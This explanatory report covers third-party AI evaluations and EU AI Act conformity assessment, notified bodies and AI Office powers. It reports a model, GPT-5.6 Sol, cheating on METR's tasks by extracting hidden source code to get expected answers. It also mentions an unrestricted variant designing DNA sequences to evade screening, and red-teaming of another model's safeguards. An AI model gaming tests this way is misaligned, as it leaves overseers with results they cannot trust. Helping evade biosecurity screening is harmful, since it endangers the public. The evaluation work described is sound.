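# How third-party AI evaluations feed into regulation: evaluators, notified bodies and regulators

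## What is a third-party AI evaluation, and what can a regulator do with one?

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system by an organisation that neither developed it nor uses it. Some evaluators measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Others study how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. Non-profit research groups, security firms and government institutes do this work, much of it on "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time.

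Regulators are interested in the results because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and have a commercial reason to release them. An outside test can correct for both problems. How much it does so depends on who arranged the test, what the evaluator could see, who reads the report, and whether that reader has any legal power to act.

### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, to a small group of organisations. Beforehand, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, had tested the model for abilities that could help someone misuse biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions. It also supplied a "railfree" variant, a version without the learned habit of refusing.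 SecureBio tested both versions on expert-level questions and multi-step computer tasks, and its own biologists questioned the railfree variant at length.

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in one task the model had to design sequences that would evade this screening. On the large majority of attempts, the railfree variant found a known method that defeats one commercial screening algorithm. The method would be awkward for a malicious actor to carry out, and the version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task outright. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the general release, records SecureBio's overall conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

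Several parties then had reason to want SecureBio's finding. OpenAI could use it to strengthen its safeguards. The DNA companies had a gap in their screening, governments are responsible for biosecurity, and the public has an interest too, although the public includes people who might use the method. SecureBio's published rules partly settle whom to tell. It shows its reports to the developer before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but the developer has no right to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio withholds hazardous details, in some cases after consulting academics, civil-society groups and governments, but this consultation does not amount to a duty to report findings to a government.

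### From commissioning to decision

Someone commissions a third-party evaluation, the evaluator obtains access, runs the tests and writes a report, and an authority then decides how to respond. In the Sol case, OpenAI controlled the commissioning and the access, SecureBio controlled most of the testing, and the two shared control of the report. It is unclear whether any authority then decided on a response.

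Developers commission most of this work themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: independent evaluations, outside reviews of the company's own methods, and "probing" by subject-matter experts, who try the model on realistic tasks from their field. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Public bodies can commission evaluators too. SecureBio has held a research contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and has taken part in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Commission's AI Office.

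Access largely determines what the evaluator can find. SecureBio obtained its DNA-screening result from a model variant that the public cannot use and only OpenAI could provide. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous and less certain.

The evaluator has the most freedom during the test. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, but chose its own methods. This freedom does not guarantee a clear result, however. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks without help, also tested Sol. It estimates how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that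 revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded the cheating attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. It considered none of these figures robust. It therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own evidence, other test scores the company had shared, for its independent conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

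Contracts matter most at the reporting stage. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with assessors. One requires the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing research from the work, and treats whatever the assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception is important for a regulator because, under such terms, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to hand over a confidential finding unless the law compels it to.

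METR worked on Sol under a similar constraint. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the text only for confidentiality, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI also wrote its own summary of the evaluation for the system card. The summary includes METR's warning about the measurement, omits the three estimates, and adds OpenAI's view that the cheating may reflect training for persistence.

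OpenAI said it had limited the June release at the US government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI then carried out further tests. On July 7, two days before the general release, a source told reporters that the administration had given the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and said all testing and meetings with the government were voluntary. Axios' account does not mention SecureBio or METR, and any influence their findings had in Washington was informal.

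### Evaluation, audit, certification

Writers use several terms for outside scrutiny of AI, often loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. The differences matter once a law attaches consequences to one of these practices.

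| Term | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures or analyses what a model or system can do, or how it behaves | SecureBio measures how well Sol evades DNA screening |
| Audit | Checks a company's claims and practices against a stated set of rules | An outside firm checks whether a developer ran every test that its own safety framework promises |
| Conformity assessment | Establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements | An assessor examines a face-recognition system against the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
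| Certification | Attests in writing that the requirements hold | A certification body attests that a company's management of AI meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | Recognises formally that an assessor is competent for a defined task | Germany's national accreditation body recognises a testing laboratory |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as an umbrella term that includes evaluation and verification. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and a frontier AI audit as one that also requires deep access to non-public information.

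METR's work for Anthropic comes closer to this than its tests of Sol do. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk might still be very low, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. A regulator can learn from such a review whether a company's reasoning supports its conclusion, which no capability score would reveal, but should not read a negative review as a finding that the model is dangerous.

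"Audit" also sounds reassuring because of its use in finance, but AI audits don't yet justify that confidence. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

The term "third-party" also comes from product standards. The first party is whoever makes the product, so OpenAI's own tests of Sol are first-party tests. The second party has an interest in the product as a user, like a bank that tries out a model before buying it. A third party is independent of both. An evaluator paid by the developer can still be a third party, though the payment gives outsiders a reason to ask how independent the evaluator is.

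Whether the evaluator tested a model or a system matters just as much. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product a company builds on it, with filters, tools, an interface and usually instructions about its purpose. The same model can look alarming or harmless depending on which of the two is tested. Sol's railfree variant designed sequences to evade screening, but the launch candidate would not. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards and found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models on that test. The railfree result shows an authority what could happen if someone got round the safeguards, while the refusal rate is evidence of how well those safeguards work.

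### The public bodies

A regulator is a public authority that applies and enforces rules. In the EU, several bodies divide this job under the AI Act, which has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system faces strict requirements because of its use or the product it belongs to. A general-purpose model, such as Sol, can perform many different tasks and go into many products.

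For high-risk systems, the arrangement has two tiers. Under the AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's website, a notifying authority is the national authority that sets up the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring conformity assessment bodies. A conformity assessment body becomes a notified body once a member state has designated it and notified the Commission, and it may then assess products under the law in question. Notified bodies are often private companies. They are not regulators, but their decisions can keep a product off the market. The market surveillance authority, another national body, checks products already on sale and can order the provider to correct or withdraw them.

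General-purpose models fall to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them along with some of the systems built on them.

Government testing institutes are a separate kind of body, with technical staff who test models but not necessarily any power over the companies that make them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI are the best known. Both belong to a network that began in November 2024 and, according to NAAIMES (2026), brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop shared methods of measurement. In spring 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that this Anthropic model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then advised organisations to install security updates,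 control access and keep proper logs, but it issued no order to Anthropic.

### What an authority can do with a result

An authority with the necessary legal powers has five broad uses for an evaluator's findings.

- It can grant or refuse entry to the market. This requires a law that makes entry conditional on an assessment, as the AI Act does for some high-risk systems. US federal law has no such condition for frontier models.
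- It can open an investigation. The finding only has to be credible enough to justify a closer look, and the authority can then ask for documents or run tests of its own.
- It can demand changes, such as stronger safeguards, narrower access or withdrawal of the product.
- It can impose a penalty. Here the result has to survive a challenge from the company's lawyers, and METR's time estimates for Sol, which vary more than twentyfold with the treatment of cheating, would make poor grounds for a fine.
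- It can learn from the result when it writes future rules or guidance. A single report may be of little use for this, but comparable reports on many models can show which risks are growing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, lists comparing systems among the things that clear reporting makes possible.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling them for all customers. According to Anthropic's account, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government had not published the order,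 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The evidence behind the order seems to have come from outside the government. Days earlier, AISI's red team, which tests a model's safeguards by attacking them, had announced that it was making progress towards a general method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that a submission from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. Amazon is a business partner of Anthropic and hardly a third-party evaluator. If the report is right, the government took its most forceful step of that summer on a finding with no formal status, using export-control powers that Congress did not design for chatbots. An authority can act on an informal result, but the company then has little chance to check the evidence, and outsiders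 cannot check it at all.

### Evaluators without powers, and powers without evaluators

The main difficulty is that few organisations have both expertise on frontier models and legal authority. Most evaluators of frontier models work by agreement with the developer and have no legal role. The developer can decline to take part, and no official has to read the report.

METR's largest exercise so far depended heavily on companies' goodwill. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final publication, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact its non-public information, and any of them could have left silently before approving the use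 of that information. A regulator could not have required them to stay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about the arrangement makes them easier to weigh.

Notified bodies have the legal role that METR lacks. Where the law requires their certificate, a company cannot sell its product without it. But they assess high-risk systems and regulated products, not frontier models themselves. If a medical device contains a general-purpose model, the notified body assesses the device. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. In the EU, that task falls to the AI Office, which can evaluate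 general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

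## How do notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems in the EU?

Most high-risk AI systems in the EU will never be assessed by a notified body. The AI Act requires outside assessment only for certain biometric systems and for products that already need it under another EU law. Providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own names, assess all other high-risk systems themselves, including software that ranks job applicants or marks exams.

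Whoever does the assessment, it covers the Act's requirements for high-risk AI: risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Which systems need outside assessment?

The procedure depends on why the system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses under eight headings. The first is biometrics, which covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and software that categorizes people by their biometric data.

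*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options that Article 43 gives the provider of a biometric system. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can either assess its own system or go to a notified body. These are European technical standards that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, give anyone who follows them a presumption of legal conformity. The provider has the same choice if it follows "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. The standards are late, so every biometric provider must use a notified body until they or common specifications arrive.

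The provider may normally choose any notified body. But for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

Products follow a different path. Section A of the Act's Annex I lists eleven EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. The manufacturer then follows the product law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements.

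In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also confirmed that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains AI. Where a product law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. Some high-risk products can therefore reach the market without an outsider examining their AI.

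| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, migration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the notified-body procedure applies | A market surveillance authority |
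| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Product, or safety component of a product, under one of the eleven laws | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

### Why hiring and education stay with the provider

For the other seven headings in Annex III, the Act prescribes internal control. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its AI, complies with the Act. It checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

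No one outside the provider has to read this documentation before the system goes on sale. A market surveillance authority can request it afterwards, but by then the system may have been used to reject many applicants.

According to the Act's recitals, the legislators limited outside assessment of these uses, at least at first, because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and these uses carry risks of a different nature. For example, knowing how lift cables fail is of little help in finding out whether a hiring tool disadvantages older women. This argument rests on what assessors were able to do in 2024, so it weakens as they gain experience. Article 43 therefore lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to these uses later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have the capacity.

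### The procedure, step by step

For example, a company might want to sell a system that spots banned spectators at stadium entrances by filming the crowd and comparing each face with a database. The example assumes that national law permits this and that no harmonised standards are available.

A remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act. A gate that checks a traveller's face against their passport photo is different because it verifies a single claimed identity.

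The company must follow the procedure in Annex VII, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces. The company first applies to a notified body. The application lists every AI system it develops under the same quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each. It also describes the quality management system and how the company keeps that system adequate. The company declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from running several assessments in parallel and keeping the most favourable.

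The body reviews the quality management system first. For the stadium software, it would ask how the company chooses the face images for training, who can stop a release after poor test results, and how complaints about false matches reach the engineers. The body then sends the company its decision and the reasons for it. If the company later wants to change the approved procedures or add another AI system to the list, it has to tell the body, which decides whether a reassessment is needed.

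A separate application covers the stadium system's technical file, which has to show that the system meets each requirement. An assessor would look in the file for error rates in poor light and across different groups of people, and for the instructions to stewards on what to do when the software reports a match.

Because documents can hide a lot, the notified body also gets full access to the company's training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, remotely if need be. It could then check for itself whether the training images include enough elderly or dark-skinned people.

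The notified body can also demand more evidence or further tests from the company. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. Annex VII does not specify those tests or set a limit on false matches. Without standards, two competent bodies could reach different conclusions about the same system, and a regulator could not easily detect the difference by comparing their certificates.

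A notified body can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and trade secret and intellectual property law still applies. Even so, the body has a legal right to request this access, which METR does not have when it tests frontier models. If the company bought its face-matching model from a supplier, Article 25 requires a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

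If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states the examination's conclusions and any conditions. The certificate and its annexes must contain enough information for others to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to check it in use. If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

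After approval, the notified body keeps the company under surveillance through periodic audits and gives it a report on each one. For these audits, the company must give the body access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI. The body may also test the certified system again. The company must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

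### Who hears about a refusal

The company knows at once that its stadium system has failed. *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* determines what the authorities learn. The notified body must tell its notifying authority about every certificate, supplement and quality-system approval it issues, and about every refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal. It must also report anything that affects its own designation, and any requests from market surveillance authorities for information about its assessment work.

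*Article 45* requires each notified body to tell the others which certificates and approvals it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. A body has to report those it has issued only if asked. Bodies that assess the same types of AI system must also share relevant information about the issues behind negative results, and all notified bodies must keep what they learn confidential.

Annex VII does not stop a company from taking a rejected system to a second notified body once the first has finished, but the second body should already know about the refusal and can ask what went wrong.

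Article 45 does not require notified bodies to tell the market surveillance authority automatically when they refuse or withdraw a certificate, even though that authority can order a product off the market. Unless the same agency is also the notifying authority, it has to ask the notified body or hear from the notifying authority. The article also sets no deadline in days. Even when the news is urgent, such as a withdrawn certificate for a system already in use at fifty stadiums, how quickly it arrives depends on how well the national authorities work together.

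These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 45* page. Notified bodies can't have much to report yet, because the requirements that a certificate would confirm don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Borrowed procedures for products

The stadium system goes through a procedure written for AI, while a lift with an AI safety component goes through one written for lifts. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, compared the procedures in the product laws with Annex VII and found that many of them suit AI poorly.

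Most procedures in EU product law use standard modules, labelled A to H, with variants. Module H1 is the closest to Annex VII because the assessor examines both the manufacturer's quality assurance and the product's design. Among the laws they examined, Jacobs and colleagues found Module H1 only in those on lifts and cableways. Several laws allow Modules B and C together. Under this combination, a notified body examines the product's design and the manufacturer then controls production itself, but no outside body has to audit the quality management system or keep it under surveillance.

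A single inspection may be enough for a toy whose parts stay the same after it leaves the factory, but it is less convincing for software that continues to learn, because the software's behaviour can drift afterwards. Users' reactions can also feed back into a system and make it gradually more biased. If nobody can fully explain how a system reaches its outputs, a single inspection will miss some of the ways it can go wrong. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the assessor has to examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour and return to check whether it does what it promised.

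The Act's original text applied only part of Annex VII to products. Assessors could examine data, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself, but they did not have to audit the quality management system unless the product law required it. The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus added the audit and deleted the provisions that had applied. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only reverse the problem, because where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, an assessor could approve the organisation without ever testing its AI.

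Under the adopted regulation, a product assessment must now cover the AI Act's requirements and include a review of the quality management system. Annex VII's rules on data, tests, model access and surveillance all apply. On paper, these provisions answer the main procedural objection.

Under the AI Act, an AI component is high-risk only if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment, and most of these laws set their assessment requirements before anyone had thought about AI. A formerly harmless product therefore stays in the same category even if AI makes it more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices. Most of them need no third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class, so the AI in them is not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The researchers call for an urgent correction, which the Digital Omnibus did not make.

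The AI Act's dependence on other laws can be awkward, as the case of machinery shows. The EU's machinery regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, and Jacobs and colleagues say it partly repairs the AI Act's classification. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the machinery regulation from the laws to which the AI Act's procedures apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

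There is still a reasonable case for borrowing procedures. If AI were assessed separately, a lift manufacturer would need two assessments and two sets of documents, and the assessors might give conflicting instructions. The body that already examines lifts also knows how a failed door sensor affects passengers, which an AI specialist might have to learn. Jacobs and colleagues themselves found that the competence requirements for product assessors are generally well suited to AI. Legislators wanted to avoid duplicate assessment from the start, and the Digital Omnibus goes further. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited.

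I would put more weight on the classification problem than on the modules.

Assessors who apply the amended rules seriously can make up for a procedure designed for toys or boilers, but they can't correct gaps in the classification because they never see the products it leaves out.

### How a company becomes a notified body

Articles 28 to 31 govern designation. An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. The authority checks the applicant's independence, competence and resources. The applicant must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not help design or market high-risk AI systems or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It needs staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the legal requirements, and it must be able to judge any work it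 subcontracts.

If the applicant qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it rests on other evidence. The applicant may act as a notified body only if none of them objects in that time.

The European Union's amending regulation made the scope of each designation more precise by adding Annex XIV, which lists codes for the systems a body may assess. One set covers the eleven product laws, another covers the three kinds of biometric system, and a third covers the underlying technology. To assess the stadium system, a body would need code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. One code covers systems based on generative AI or general-purpose models, and another covers emerging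 technologies, including AI agents. A body with expertise in face recognition may therefore not be designated to assess a chatbot that infers emotions. The Commission can revise the list as the technology changes.

The regulation reduces the paperwork for organisations that already assess products. They can submit a single application and go through a single assessment for both the product law and the AI Act, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. It can reuse its existing documents and certificates, and it normally deals with the authority that already supervises it.

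Existing product assessors may assess AI under the AI Act before they are designated for it, but only if their notification under the product law included a check of their independence and competence on the points that the AI Act specifies. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

According to the regulation's recitals, the interim powers last 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they end in January 2028, but the high-risk requirements for products don't begin until 2 August 2028. If the recital is right about the limit, the powers help only manufacturers who want an assessment before it is mandatory. An organisation that applies for designation on the last day would then need to receive it within about six months to be ready for the requirements. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying, so it is not entirely clear what happens to a body whose application is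 still pending.

The requirements for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed both start dates, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling a single unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. If the stadium company sells its first system in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

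### How many assessors are there?

Under Article 35, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, with their identification numbers and the activities they are designated for (DATUREX, *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*). Companies' announcements are less reliable than this list because they tend not to distinguish clearly between accreditation and notification.

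On 10 March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI systems under the AI Act. According to its notice, the Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted the accreditation, which covers remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three types of system.

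The report about DEKRA is therefore correct on accreditation. But DEKRA's notice also describes the company as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", which overstates its status if it means the assessment that the law requires. RvA has confirmed DEKRA's competence, but a notifying authority still has to designate the company and notify the Commission, and the period for objections has to pass. Neither company's notice mentions any of these steps.

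RvA's rules treat accreditation and notification separately. *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025) covers accreditation for the purpose of notification, and refers to a separate information system, NANDO, for the publication of notified bodies. Under an RvA policy published in the Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2022), RvA will not name a European directive in an accreditation if the directive requires notified status and the organisation neither has nor seeks it. If RvA treats the AI Act in the same way, DEKRA and BSI presumably intend to become notified bodies.

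Their notices show that two organisations held accreditation in March 2026, but not that either was a notified body. Only the Commission's list can show how many bodies had been designated by December 2026.

*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. Team-NB's members have an interest in quick designation, but the legislators' own reasons for the postponement also support the warning. The shortage would hurt biometric providers most, because they cannot assess their own systems without harmonised standards or common specifications. If these are missing and no notified body has the right codes in December 2027, a new biometric system cannot lawfully go on sale.

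### Systems under the AI Office

The Commission itself takes charge of assessing some systems. Article 75, as amended, puts two groups under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The second is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first group include AI in products covered by EU product laws, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems for law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

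If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it assessed and tested before it goes on sale. Few systems will meet both conditions, because most Annex III uses rely on internal control and the product exception removes many of the others. Biometric systems are the most likely to qualify, such as an emotion-recognition service that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

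The provider applies to the Commission, but notified bodies still carry out the tests and assessments. The Commission must entrust these to bodies designated under the AI Act, which then act on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly but, unlike the stadium company, does not choose it. The Commission can withdraw the assignment with immediate effect if a body performs its tasks inadequately.

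The result also reaches the enforcing authority more directly. In the national system, the notified body reports a refusal to the notifying authority, and the market surveillance authority may have to ask for it. Here the notified body works for the Commission, whose AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the same system. The AI Office can order access, inspect the company's premises, impose fines and take the system off the market.

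## How does the European Commission use outside experts to evaluate general-purpose models?

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must then give them access. Developers who follow a voluntary code also hire outside evaluators and pass the results to the Commission's AI Office. No notified body certifies general-purpose models, and developers do not need a permit to put them on the EU market.

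Both arrangements mainly concern models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, which could seriously harm public health, security or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

### Evaluators hired by the developer

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but doesn't specify who must do the testing. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta declined in 2025 and had to show compliance another way.

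Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Every signatory has to consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A signatory can do without an external evaluator for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that it should pose no more of that risk than an earlier model that the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The second is when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is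 acceptable. Some such exception is probably unavoidable because so few evaluators are available, but the developer is the first to judge whether its own search was good enough.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential business information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission. After releasing the model, the developer must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

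These qualifications cover competence in more detail than independence, and the AI Office has begun work on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations. At the workshop, the AI Office proposed a way to score evaluators, who should have domain expertise and evaluation skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may change. A developer choosing an evaluator today therefore has some idea of what the AI Office will look for, but the score an evaluator would need has not been settled.

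### What the AI Office receives

The results reach the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The developer must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, its capabilities and its expected uses;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margins it has allowed, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold;
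- the results of its risk assessment and a description of its safeguards, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and an explanation of why the developer chose those evaluators;
- the access and resources the evaluators had, and whether their input affected the decision to release the model;
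- if no external evaluator took part, an explanation of which exception applies.

In a Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI would have to explain why it chose SecureBio for the biological tests and mention the railfree variant it supplied. The random samples let the AI Office see what the model wrote, not just its score. Evaluators can also describe their access directly to the AI Office if the developer arranges it, which would give officials a second account of the test conditions.

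The AI Office still sees mostly what developers have chosen to commission and write down. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

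### When the Commission can evaluate a model itself

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information about a general-purpose model (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), request changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the highest category, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

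The AI Office must question the developer before it can evaluate a model for compliance. It does not have to do so when investigating systemic risk, so it could go straight to an evaluation if it had reason to think a model was dangerous. Before requesting access to a model, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

The scientific panel, a group of outside specialists, advises the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*,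 is a member. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest.

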